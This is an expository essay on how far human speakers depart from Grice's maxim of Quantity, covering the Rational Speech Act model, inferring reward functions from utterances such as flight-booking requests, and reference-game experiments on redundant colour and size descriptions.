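# How Far Human Speakers Depart from Gricean Informativeness, and What That Means for Learning Values from Language

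## The informative speaker in Grice's theory and in models of value learning

Gricean informativeness, named after the British philosopher of language Paul Grice, is the idea that a cooperative speaker tells the listener as much as the listener needs to know and no more. The idea matters most when words can be read in two ways. Suppose a customer tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The customer may be using "JetBlue" only as a convenient way to identify one flight on today's list. Or the customer may like flying JetBlue, in which case a good agent would remember that next month, when the list is different.

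Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a program that weighs readings like these against each other. In their example, the JetBlue flight is also expensive, so the customer could have asked for "the expensive flight" and got the same seat. They take the customer's choice of "JetBlue" as evidence that the airline was what mattered. This inference is sound if the speaker chooses words based on what the agent will learn from them, but the wording is weak evidence if the speaker says the first thing that comes to mind.

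Programs that learn what people want from what they say often assume that speakers are careful. But real speakers add unneeded detail, rely on things the listener cannot see, and leave out things the listener needs. How much this matters depends on what Grice claimed and which of his ideas the programs use.

### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that conversations are, to some degree, joint efforts: the people in them recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept. From this he drew the cooperative principle, which tells speakers to contribute whatever that purpose requires at the stage the conversation has reached. Under it he put four groups of maxims. Quality concerns truth and evidence, Relation asks for relevance, and Manner asks for clarity, brevity and order. The Maxim of Quantity concerns how much to say, and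 it has two parts:

1. "Make your contribution as informative as is required", where what is required depends on what the conversation is for at that point.
2. "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required."

His analogy was mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, and not two or six.

Grice had doubts from the start about the second part of his maxim of Quantity, which tells speakers not to give more information than is required. He allowed that saying too much might waste time without breaching cooperation. But extra information can also raise side issues and mislead hearers who assume it has a point. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance makes the second part unnecessary. He expressed no such doubts about the first part, which tells speakers to give as much information as is required. The difference matters because much of the experimental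 evidence against "Gricean speakers" concerns the second part, which Grice was ready to give up.

*When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the two failures with a scene in which a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin lie on a table, and the speaker wants the small one. "The small pin" is enough to identify it. "The small blue pin" is an example of overspecification, which means including a detail the listener does not strictly need. "The blue pin" is an example of underspecification, because it omits the detail the listener needs to tell the two blue pins apart. Linguists call all three phrases referring expressions because they pick out an object.

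Whether a phrase is informative enough depends on what the listener already knows. In Grice's account, a hearer works out what a speaker has implied from the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. All of these must be available to both people, and both must know or assume that they are. Such shared information is usually called common ground, while information that only one of the two has is privileged information. If the customer's screen shows one JetBlue flight and the agent's shows two, the second flight is the agent's privileged information. The customer's request then gives too little information, although the customer sees no sign of this.

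Grice introduced the cooperative principle as something participants will *expect* of one another, other things being equal, and Degen and colleagues likewise describe the maxims as a guide to listeners' expectations. The maxims are therefore mostly about what listeners expect rather than how people talk, and a rambling or cryptic utterance does not necessarily refute them. Listeners can draw on the expectation even when a speaker falls short of it. In Grice's example, two people are planning a trip through France and would like to visit a friend. One asks where the friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less informative than the plan requires, but the listener still assumes cooperation and concludes that the speaker does not know the town and will not make one up.

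In a second example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the pupil's work, knows that the reader wants to hear about it, and has chosen to write, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice calls this flouting a maxim, which means breaking it so openly that the listener looks for a reason. He also allowed that a speaker may opt out ("my lips are sealed") or break a maxim quietly, and warned that a quiet violation is liable to mislead the listener.

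Individual lapses, even many of them, leave Grice's theory of inference intact, because it concerns what listeners expect of speakers. But Grice also asked why listeners are entitled to expect speakers to follow the maxims. His first answer was that people do follow them, having learned to as children and never lost the habit. He called this answer dull but adequate and looked for a deeper one, that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation. He was not certain he could show this. The first answer is an empirical claim, and it would be weakened if ordinary speakers departed from the maxims in a consistent pattern. Such a pattern would be a bigger problem for anyone who builds the expectation into a machine and acts on the results.

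### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model expresses in probabilities the maxims that Grice stated in words, and most work on inferring values from language starts from this model. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) describes the basic version as three modelled people, each reasoning about the one before.

The first is a literal listener, who uses only the conventional meanings of words:

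$$P_{L_0}(w \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](w)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $P(w)$ is how likely the listener thought $w$ was before hearing $u$. The term $[\![u]\!](w)$ equals 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false (some later models use graded meanings instead). The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the listener computes the right-hand side for every state and then rescales the results to add up to one. The literal listener therefore rules out the states in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

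The second is a speaker who knows the true state and chooses words for their effect on the literal listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]\big)$$

The logarithm measures informativeness and is highest when the literal listener, on hearing $u$, becomes certain of the right state. The cost term covers whatever makes an utterance harder to produce, such as its length. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how rational the speaker is. At $\alpha = 0$ the speaker picks utterances at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the speaker chooses the best one more often.

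The third is a pragmatic listener, who asks why the speaker chose these words over others and reasons backwards by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u) \propto P(w)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid w)$$

Degen matches the truth test to Grice's maxim of Quality, informativeness to Quantity, and cost to part of Manner. The second part of Quantity, which tells speakers not to say more than is required, fits least well. Calling the small pin "small and blue" informs the literal listener exactly as well as calling it "small", so the speaker prefers the shorter description only if the extra words have a cost.

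Degen works through an old example from pragmatics in which there are four cookies and the speaker says that Alex ate some of them. The speaker could also have said "all" or "none". Listeners usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", though the sentence is also literally true if Alex ate all four. Suppose that every number of cookies eaten, from zero to four, is equally likely beforehand, that words take no effort to produce, and that $\alpha = 1$.

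On hearing "some", the literal listener rules out zero and gives each of the other four numbers a probability of 0.25. On hearing "all", the listener is certain that Alex ate four. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four is therefore four times as likely to say "all" as "some" (0.8 against 0.2), because the literal listener gives the true number a probability of 1 after "all" and 0.25 after "some". If Alex ate one, two or three, only "some" is true, so the speaker always says it. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener gives the four possibilities weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, then divides each weight by their sum, 3.2, to get its probability.

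| Cookies eaten | Literal listener, on hearing "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |

The probability that Alex ate everything falls from 25% to about 6% entirely because of a word the speaker did not use.

It also comes from the speaker the listener has in mind, and changing that speaker changes the result even when the utterance stays the same. With $\alpha = 2$, a more exacting speaker, the 6% becomes about 2%. If "all" were harder to say, with an extra cost of $\ln 4$, a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would be as likely to say "some" as "all", and the listener's figure would be 14%. Prior beliefs matter as well. Degen points out that if Alex is known for clearing the plate, "some" weakens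 the belief that all the cookies are gone but need not overturn it. If the listener starts out 80% sure that Alex ate all four and splits the rest evenly, the listener ends up about 71% sure.

If the speaker only glimpsed the plate, however, "some" may be all they could honestly say. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) used the model to predict that a listener's interpretation should depend on what the speaker knows, and people's judgments in two experiments fitted the prediction well.

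Results like that concern listeners and should not be carried over to speakers. Goodman and Frank (2016) explain in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that the "rational" in the model's name means that listeners idealise speakers as rational, perhaps optimistically. The paper treats how rational speakers really are as a separate question, and cites a large body of evidence that they are egocentric and prone to error. An RSA model can therefore predict human listeners very well while describing human speakers badly. This may not matter to a psychologist studying comprehension, but it is the main problem for a program that has to infer what the speaker wants.

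### From an utterance to a reward function

To infer values with the same machinery, one changes what the listener is uncertain about. In place of the number of cookies put a reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome is for a person. In the flight example it can be a list of weights $\theta$, one for each feature of a flight (airline, price, number of stops and so on), and the value of a flight is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The listener hears an utterance $u$ in a context $c$, here the list of flights on offer, and computes

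$$P_{L}(\theta \mid u, c) \propto P_{S}(u \mid \theta, c)\,P(\theta)$$

Preferences are more credible when they were more plausible to begin with and when they would have made a person more likely to say what they said in that context. The inference therefore depends heavily on $P_S$, the model of the speaker.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, whose experiment had people play guides to mushroom foragers, changed the speaker's goal. In place of making the listener's beliefs accurate, their speaker tries to maximise the reward that the listener will collect by acting on the utterance. Lin and colleagues mixed two motives. With some weight $\lambda$ the speaker wants the agent to pick the right flight now, and with weight $1-\lambda$ the speaker wants to describe lasting preferences:

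$$P_S(u \mid \theta, c) = \lambda\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, c) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the second term adds. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of customer, one who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights, and one flight on the list is both. Each kind of customer wants that flight, and "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well. A listener who considers only which flight the customer chose stays at 50–50 on which kind of customer is speaking. Now suppose that when customers describe their tastes, JetBlue fans mention JetBlue nine times in ten, and lovers of expensive flights mention it one time in ten. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a JetBlue fan says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the other customer says it with probability 0.3.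 A listener who hears that phrase and takes both terms into account is 70% sure that the customer is a JetBlue fan.

Lin and colleagues tested their model on 2,568 utterances from pairs of online workers. In each pair, a customer received a hidden set of eight weights and had to get an assistant to book flights that fit them. The researchers then measured how often the inferred weights picked the best of three flights in new, random sets, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Inference from the chosen flights alone reached 52.8%, from the descriptions alone 57.8%, and from both 59.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from treating the words as descriptions of what people like, and the full model added a little more. However, the test favoured informative speakers. The players scored points when the assistant guessed right, and the researchers evaluated their models on the 91 highest-scoring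 games of 813, chosen because the two players had understood each other best, so the result includes few customers who communicate badly.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

An older way to learn what people want is to watch what they do. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function that best explains a person's actions. This requires an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that researchers in this tradition often take for granted that people approximately maximise expected utility.

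Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns one into the other, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Watching for longer does not help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

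Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior also fails to identify their values. The hypotheses that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they want precisely to perform each action they perform, are about as simple as any. Every sensible account of someone's values also has a reversed version, equally simple to within a small constant, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it. The sensible account must include detailed information about human biases, so it is probably longer than the first two, though they offer this last step as a conjecture with supporting arguments, not a proof.

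They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house and calls. She may want money and think Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident play has convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Either motive would lead her to call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

Most people would find out what someone wants by asking. Armstrong and Mindermann say that choosing between combinations of values and rationality that fit the same behaviour requires "normative assumptions", claims about people's values or rationality that observation cannot supply. One candidate is that people's statements about what they want are accurate. The post *Normative assumptions: regret* applies this to statements of regret. If someone steers away from a sword and later claims to have wanted it, the assumption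 implies that steering away was a mistake. It is still possible that the person acted sensibly and reports their preferences backwards, but that explanation takes longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity, which was no help before, now helps somewhat. A companion post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, considers extending the assumption from regret to what people say in general, but notes that people sometimes lie, mislead, or leave out part of the truth.

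Grice's informative speaker is one candidate for an assumption that is "less than the full truth". Speech is behaviour, so the impossibility result covers it, and an assumption about speakers is also an assumption about the planner. It has a practical advantage over the others because experimenters can test it. They can assign someone a set of preferences, as Lin and colleagues did, and record what the person then says. This shows how people put preferences into words, at least when the preferences are assigned.

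### What the ideal speaker takes for granted

A learner's model of the speaker is misspecified when it doesn't match the speaker the learner actually hears. Sumers and colleagues illustrate the danger with Alice and Bob from the cookie example. If Bob's model of Alice is wrong, his inferences about her will be wrong, and he can even end up worse off than if he had taken her literally. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) contains such a case. A pragmatic listener believes that the speaker is giving advice for many future choices when the speaker has only the next few in mind, so the listener generalises too far and collects less reward than a literal listener. Treating the speaker's time horizon as unknown made the listener's inferences more cautious and avoided the loss.

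The model can be wrong about more than the speaker's time horizon. Its equations combine several idealisations of the speaker, and a real person may satisfy some but not others.

This speaker must have an accurate picture of what the listener knows, because the speaker's equation contains the literal listener's beliefs. When people fit an utterance to what a particular listener knows and needs, psychologists call it audience design. The opposite is egocentric speech, in which speakers go by what they themselves know or see even when the listener's knowledge calls for something else. If the customer forgets that the agent has a different list and says "the JetBlue flight," the agent may pick the wrong flight and then draw the wrong conclusions about the customer's tastes.

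The ideal speaker also weighs the alternatives. "Some" suggested "not all" only because the speaker could have said "all" and didn't. The cookie example had three possible sentences, but English has infinitely many, so a modeller has to decide which ones the speaker might have considered. Degen notes that RSA has no theory of which these are. The choice matters because in experiments people found "some" a less natural description of small numbers once "two" and "three" were among the alternatives. Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of short utterances from their training data. A customer in a hurry may never have thought of saying "the expensive flight", in which case we can learn nothing about price from the fact that they didn't say it.

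This speaker also avoids unnecessary words, because each word carries a small penalty. A listener who believes this will find a purpose for every word, even one the speaker added for no reason. Grice saw this risk in saying too much. Lin and colleagues encountered it with the request "i like the cheap jetblue flight", where it is hard to tell whether the person likes JetBlue or only used the name to single out one cheap flight among several. If people mention airlines out of habit, this listener will wrongly infer that they prefer those airlines.

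Finally, the ideal speaker mentions what matters, so the listener can treat an omission as evidence. Suppose a customer who cared a great deal about price would almost certainly say so. Then, for a request $u$ that leaves price out, $P_S(u \mid \theta, c)$ is tiny for every set of weights $\theta$ that puts a lot on price, and hearing $u$ pushes the listener towards believing that the customer cares little about the ticket's price. A literal listener would not change its beliefs about price. Sumers and colleagues count it as a strength of their pragmatic listener that it can learn about features the speaker never named. How far the pragmatic listener should update depends on the omission rate, the probability that a speaker fails to mention something that matters to them.

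Lin and colleagues want the model to stay uncertain in their own example, because a customer who asks for an expensive JetBlue flight may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal. Grice's letter of reference supports a much stronger conclusion because the teacher knew the pupil's philosophy, knew that the reader wanted to hear about it, and chose to write anyway. Someone booking a flight may not have thought about price at all, or may have assumed that everyone likes to pay less and that there was no need to mention it.

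## Experiments on redundant description

Most of the evidence on overspecification comes from the reference game, in which one person describes an object so that another can pick it out. Degen and colleagues ran a typical one online. Both players saw the same three to five pictures, arranged differently on each screen, and a thick border on the speaker's screen marked the target. The speaker typed a message into a chat box, the listener clicked on a picture, and both then learned whether the choice was correct. The experimenters warned players that words like "left" and "right" would be useless because the layouts differed, so speakers had to rely on the object's own properties.

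Experimenters count a word as redundant if the listener could identify the object without it. Koolen, Gatt and colleagues (2011) use this definition in *Factors causing overspecification in definite descriptions*, but concede that it is stricter than what Grice meant, since speakers can have purposes besides identifying an object. Treating identification as the only purpose makes Grice's maxim testable, but a word that is redundant by this definition may still be useful for another purpose.

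Researchers then have to classify the utterances by the properties they mention. Degen and colleagues let people write whatever they liked, had a script search each message for colour and size words, and corrected the results by hand. They coded each message as mentioning colour only, size only, or both. They dropped 101 of 2,177 trials, mostly because the messages fitted none of these categories, and analysed the remaining 2,076.

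### Pechmann and the apple on the towel

One of the most cited early rates of redundant description comes from an experiment that the psychologist Thomas Pechmann published in 1989. Speakers had to identify one object among others that differed from it in type, colour, size or some combination of these. Koolen and colleagues report that 21% of the descriptions contained at least one redundant attribute. That attribute was colour in 98% of these cases, according to a review by Davies and Katsos in *Reference and Informativeness as cognitive processes in verbal communication*. Pechmann thought this happened because people start talking before they have finished looking and can name a colour without comparing the object to anything else. In an earlier study with Werner Deutsch, from 1982, speakers chose one of eight objects as a birthday present and over-described it 28% of the time. The figure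 was 60% in a 1984 experiment of Pechmann's.

*Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) tested the maxim without using colour. Ten students looked at grey pictures and told a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, how to move real objects to match them. A typical display held an apple on a towel, a toy frog, an empty towel and an empty box. The speakers knew that the partner's objects might be laid out differently, and a screen between them prevented pointing. The partner said "okay" after each move and never commented on the instructions.

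With one apple in the display, "put the apple in the box" is enough, but speakers added a detail, typically "the apple on the towel", in 30% of trials. With two apples, they did so in 98%, so they almost never left out a detail that the partner needed. Speakers added the redundant detail twice as often when the apple was going to another towel (40%) as when it was going to the box (20%), but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real. The overall rate is also uncertain. The test statistic that Engelhardt and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 50%, which means the ten speakers differed a good deal among themselves.

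The count also depends on how the word "other" is coded. When the apple moved between towels, about 97% of instructions marked the destination as "the other towel" or something similar. Engelhardt and colleagues treated this as avoiding underspecification, though they noted that a partner could hardly go wrong without it, since nobody can move an apple to the towel it is already on. A stricter coder could have called nearly all of these instructions redundant.

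They then tested whether listeners mind instructions that say too little or too much. Twenty-two other students saw photographs of a scene before and after a move, heard an instruction, and rated it from 1 (incorrect) through 3 (adequate) to 5 (perfect). When there were two apples, instructions that specified which apple to move averaged 4.35, and those that didn't averaged 2.8. When there was one apple, redundant instructions averaged 4.52 and short ones 4.02, but the comparison was unfair because the short version for moves between towels was "put the apple on the towel", which people disliked for not saying "other". The experimenters fixed this in a follow-up, where the short instructions averaged 4.69 and 4.64 for the two kinds of move and the redundant ones 4.41 and 4.21, a difference that was not statistically significant.

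Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that listeners do not think worse of over-descriptions and that people are "only moderately Gricean". The production results support the second claim better than the ratings support the first. In the follow-up, listeners rated the short instruction higher for both kinds of move. In the original version, the short instruction lacked nothing for moves to the box, and listeners rated it 4.91, against 4.30 for the longer one, a gap larger than its margin of error. Listeners clearly minded a missing detail much more than an extra one, but this does not mean they were indifferent to extra detail.

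### Which details people add

Speakers add unneeded colours much more often than unneeded sizes. In the scene with the pins, people often say "the small blue pin" when "small" would do, but seldom say "the big red pin" when "red" would do. Van Gompel and colleagues measured this difference in *Conceptualization in reference production* (2019). According to Degen and colleagues, speakers in those experiments also mentioned colour in 79% of cases where size was enough, but also mentioned size in only 7% of cases where colour was enough.

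Speakers also mention colour more often when the objects in a scene vary more. Koolen, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2013), in *The Effect of Scene Variation on the Redundant Use of Color*, showed speakers pieces of furniture that either differed along few dimensions or varied in type, size and colour. Colour was never necessary, but speakers mentioned it more in the more varied scenes. Degen and colleagues later gave two conflicting sets of rates for this effect. One is 4–10% in the less varied scenes and 27–28% in the more varied ones, and the other is 4% and 24% in one experiment and 9% and 18% in the other. In both sets the rate at least doubled. Any mention of colour counted, so the figures include some descriptions that were not enough to identify the object, such as "the brown chair" where the listener needed the size.

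Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts, in *How distractor objects trigger referential overspecification*, used more realistic scenes and found that speakers were more likely to add colour when the scene was cluttered. The particular objects nearby also had an effect, and speakers added colour most when another object of the same type had a different colour.

Degen and colleagues' own experiment examined colour, size and variation together. They recruited 58 pairs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each pair played 72 rounds. Half were fillers in which neither colour nor size was needed to identify the target. In the other 36, all the objects were of one type, such as pins or combs, and either colour alone or size alone was enough. The researchers measured variation as the share of the other objects that differed from the target in the redundant attribute. For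 example, if size alone identifies a small blue pin and three of the four other pins are not blue, the variation is 0.75.

Speakers again added redundant colour far more often than redundant size. Going by the regression coefficient, the odds of adding a redundant colour were about 34 times the odds of adding a redundant size at an average level of variation. (Van Gompel and colleagues' 79% against 7% gives an odds ratio of about 50.) Increasing variation from 0 to 0.75 multiplied the odds of a redundant colour by about 75 and those of a redundant size by about 14. A fourteenfold increase in the odds can still leave redundant size uncommon. If speakers added it 1% of the time in a uniform scene, the rate would rise to about 12%.

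Degen and colleagues believed they were the first to show that variation affects the use of redundant size words. It is less certain that variation affects redundant colour words more than redundant size words. They found a significant difference, but in a fuller model that let the effect of variation differ across speakers and across objects, the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

Speakers' use of colour words also depends on what the object normally looks like. Degen and colleagues describe earlier work by Westerbeek and others in which speakers who could see only one banana never said "the yellow banana", sometimes said "the brown banana", and almost always said "the blue banana". Under the coding rule, all three colour words are equally redundant. People follow a similar pattern with nouns. They say "the dog" where "the animal" would single out the same creature, and they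 tend to say "the penguin" even when "the bird" would do.

People sometimes add other details more often than colour. Zevakhina, Dongarova and colleagues (2024), in *Over-specification of small, borderline cardinalities and color in referential communication*, studied number words. Russian speakers saw a grid of four cells, each containing a group of identical shapes, such as triangles in one and stars in another. After five seconds one cell lit up for 0.3 seconds, and the speaker described it to an experimenter. Every cell held a different shape, so naming the shape was always enough to identify the cell.

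In one version, all four cells had the same colour and the same number of shapes, so neither detail could distinguish them. Speakers still gave the number in about 70% of their 1,192 descriptions and the colour in about 48%. They almost never gave the colour without the number. In another version, the cells differed in both respects, and speakers gave each detail in about 79% of descriptions. The researchers suggest that small numbers stand out even more than colours because people can take in up to about four things at a glance without counting, an ability psychologists call subitizing. They also suggest that colour stands out as much as number when the cells differ in colour.

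A second experiment with five to eight shapes per cell fits this explanation. Speakers gave the number in 48% of descriptions when the shapes stood in neat rows or groups, and in 28% when they were scattered, even though the scattered shapes stayed lit longer. But the high rates for small numbers may be partly due to the instructions, which told people to look carefully at all four cells. Some speakers added even more detail, such as the arrangement of the triangles. When the experimenters checked that these speakers had understood the task, they said that describing everything was easier and that they felt obliged to do it.

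### Davies and Katsos's challenge

Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, argued that Engelhardt and colleagues' task encouraged redundant descriptions. The displays were complicated, the presence of two towels drew attention to towels, and the apple on its towel was the only object sitting on another object. The rating scale may also have hidden listeners' objections to redundancy. If 3 means "adequate" and 5 means that the instruction could not be better, a listener may give a 4 or 5 to any instruction with more than the minimum information.

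They first repeated the rating task with new photographs and a new question, still on a five-point scale but now running from "very unnatural" to "very natural". Twenty-four students rated the redundant instructions 4.10 on average and the short, sufficient ones 4.71, and this time the difference was significant. However, the redundant instructions did not score significantly lower than instructions of the same length whose extra words were needed to distinguish between two candidates (4.26), so people may have just disliked long instructions.

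The next experiment, by Davies and Katsos, dealt with that problem. A cartoon speaker asked for one of four separate objects, with nothing to move and no object on top of another. Naturalness ratings averaged 3.95 for redundant requests, such as "pass me the big star" when only one star was in view. Sufficient requests averaged 4.87 with no adjective and 4.70 with a necessary one, so length alone could not explain the lower ratings for redundant requests. Requests that left out a necessary adjective were rated lowest, at 3.51. These results are good evidence that listeners notice a pointless adjective, at least when a researcher asks them to judge how natural a request sounds.

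Finally, 24 speakers asked for objects in similar displays. Of their 960 descriptions, 81 (8.4%) contained a redundant detail, a much lower rate than the 30% for the apple on the towel. Colour made up 54% of the redundant details and size 20%. When two objects of the same kind were in view, speakers left out something necessary about 3% of the time.

The low rate partly reflects the design of the experiment. Davies and Katsos had first shown each picture on its own to other people, and excluded any that more than 60% of them described with an adjective. They dropped a broken cup, for example, because 88% of the descriptions called it "broken". This was sensible for the rating task, because it gave listeners no special reason to expect an adjective, but it also removed the objects whose features people are most inclined to mention. Blue bananas would probably have been excluded too. The speakers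 were also talking to a photograph of a listener on a screen, and Davies and Katsos accept that they might have given more redundant descriptions to a live partner.

Engelhardt's team replied in a discussion note, *Are listeners ‘fully’ Gricean?*, that they had never claimed people are completely insensitive to the maxim. Both groups found that speakers sometimes add unnecessary details but rarely omit necessary ones, and that listeners object more to omissions. They disagree about whether the second part of the maxim has any effect. Davies and Katsos's ratings suggest that it does, but that other pressures can outweigh it.

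### Why the rates differ so much

The rates run from under a tenth to over nine tenths.

| Study | What speakers described | Descriptions with a redundant detail |
|---|---|---|
| van Gompel and colleagues | Objects that colour alone identified | 7% (size added) |
| Davies and Katsos | One of four separate objects | 8.4% |
| Pechmann (1989) | One object among others differing in type, colour or size | 21% |
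| Engelhardt and colleagues | An object resting on another object | 30% |
| Zevakhina and colleagues | Groups of shapes, all cells alike in colour and number | 70% |
| van Gompel and colleagues | Objects that size alone identified | 79% (colour added) |
| Zevakhina and colleagues | Groups of shapes, cells differing in colour and number | 91% |

Much of the spread comes from the display. Besides variation and clutter, it matters whether something nearby shares a feature with the target. Davies and Katsos describe an experiment by Carbary and Tanenhaus in which speakers over-described 11% of targets when the other objects had nothing in common with them, and 25% when one did. For example, a striped shirt might appear beside a striped cat, where mentioning the stripes did not help anyone find the shirt. Koolen and colleagues also found more redundancy when people described several targets at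 once, and when the targets had more attributes to choose from, as people do compared with furniture. Whether the speakers wrote or spoke made no difference.

The colours used in experiments may exaggerate speakers' preference for mentioning colour. Viethen, van Vessem and colleagues point out in *Color in Reference Production* that most of the findings come from displays whose colours were as different as possible and had simple names. Speakers may be less inclined to mention colour when the objects are two shades of greenish grey.

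Which details are worth including depends on the task. Maes, Arts and Noordman asked people to write instructions for using a radio alarm clock, and Koolen and colleagues report that 52% of first references to its parts, and 75% of later ones, contained more than the reader needed to identify them. Writers included more when the reader was meant to learn a lasting skill than when the reader had to do something once. The coding rule is weakest here, because someone teaching a skill wants to do more than help the reader find the right button now.

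In Davies and Katsos's production experiment, speakers could inspect the whole display before they learned which object was the target. This preview probably does not explain the low rate of 8.4%, because an earlier experiment of theirs without it gave a rate of 6%. Time to look seems relevant because Pechmann proposed that people speak before they have finished looking. Davies and Katsos (2010) had already observed that speakers generally over-inform little when there are few objects and the differences between them are clear.

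The evidence is mixed on whether speakers over-describe more when they have a listener. Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers found that speakers over-described more for an actual listener than for an imagined one, which fits the idea that people add detail to be helpful. But in Zevakhina and colleagues' study, six people in the version with varied colours and numbers could not arrange a video call and recorded their descriptions alone, and they included both the colour and the number every time. The researchers did not assign these six to work alone, so the comparison is weak, and the six may have been unusually thorough people.

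Feedback differed between the studies too. Degen and colleagues' players learned after every round whether the listener had chosen correctly, while Engelhardt and colleagues' speakers heard only "okay". A speaker who sees short descriptions succeed might drop the redundant words. But a partner who can complain makes it safer to start talking before checking every object, which could lead to more redundant words. These experiments did not vary feedback by itself, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

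Speakers' descriptions in one trial also affect their descriptions in the next. Pechmann noticed in 1984 that someone who had just described a yellow flower would call the next one "the green flower", even with no other flower in view. The colour wasn't needed to identify the flower, but it marked a contrast with the one the speaker had just described. An experimenter who codes each trial separately will count it as overspecification.

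In Zevakhina and colleagues' experiment with small groups, people stuck to one way of describing the shapes in about 90% of their responses on average, and more than 40% of them never changed. A redundancy rate of 30% could therefore mean that everyone adds an unneeded detail about a third of the time, or that a third of the speakers always do so and the rest never do. Redundancy may also vary by language. Zevakhina and colleagues cite findings that English speakers, who put colour words before the noun, use them redundantly more often than Spanish speakers, who usually put them after it.

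These differences matter to a listener who takes an extra word as a sign that the speaker cares about something. Suppose that people with a special reason to mention an attribute always mention it, that everyone else does so as often as the speakers in these games, and that the listener initially sees a 10% chance that the speaker has such a reason. A redundant size word, at the 7% rate, should raise this to about 61%, while a redundant colour word, at the 79% rate, should raise it only to about 12%. In the most uniform of the furniture scenes, where people added colour about 4% of the time, a redundant colour word should raise it to about 74%. If the speaker names the colour of everything, it should stay at 10%.

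## Models that treat redundancy as useful, and tests of them

People add redundant colour words more often than redundant size words, and add more of them in varied scenes. Carelessness alone would not obviously produce either pattern. Researchers have suggested that the extra words may help the listener, or that they may spare the speaker the work of finding out which words the listener needs. These explanations differ on when people will add such words, and a listener who wants to discount them has to know when to expect them.

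### Words that fit objects by degree

In the basic RSA model, a word is either true or false of an object, so with the three pins on the table, "small blue" identifies the intended pin no better than "small". The model could favour the longer description only if two words took less effort than one, which Degen and colleagues reject as implausible.

Their repair is to let a word fit an object to some degree between 0 and 1. In their worked example, a size word fits an object of that size to degree 0.8 and any other object to degree 0.2. Colour words are sharper, at 0.99 and 0.01. The fit of a two-word description is the product of the fits of its words. The literal listener then divides the probability among the objects $o$ in proportion to $\mathcal{L}(u,o)$, the degree to which the utterance $u$ fits each one:

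$$P_{L_0}(o \mid u) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(u,o)}{\sum_{o'} \mathcal{L}(u,o')}$$

| Description | Fit to big blue pin | Fit to big red pin | Fit to small blue pin | Chance that the listener picks the pin the speaker means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.667 |
| "small blue" | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.792 | 0.792 / 0.992 = 0.798 |
| "red" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 / 1.01 = 0.980 |
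| "big red" | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.002 | 0.792 / 0.802 = 0.988 |

After hearing "small", a listener still gives each big pin a one-in-six chance of being the target. Adding "blue" doesn't help rule out the big blue pin, but it nearly rules out the red one. A speaker who wants the big red pin gains very little from adding "big", because "red" has already removed nearly all the doubt.

The same arithmetic explains why people mention colour more often in varied scenes. Suppose the small blue pin is among four big ones, and "small" gives the listener a 0.50 chance of picking it. Adding "blue" leaves that chance unchanged if all four big pins are blue, but raises it to 0.80 if three of them are red.

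Degen and colleagues' published table for the three pins has different numbers, 0.48 for "small" and 0.50 for "small blue". These come from raising $e$ to the power of each fit before dividing by the total, a step missing from the printed equation. Under the printed equation, a true extra word never lowers the listener's chance of success, because it multiplies the right object's fit by at least as much as any other object's. With the exponential step, a true extra word can lower that chance, as when adding "big" to "red" reduces it from 0.57 to 0.52.

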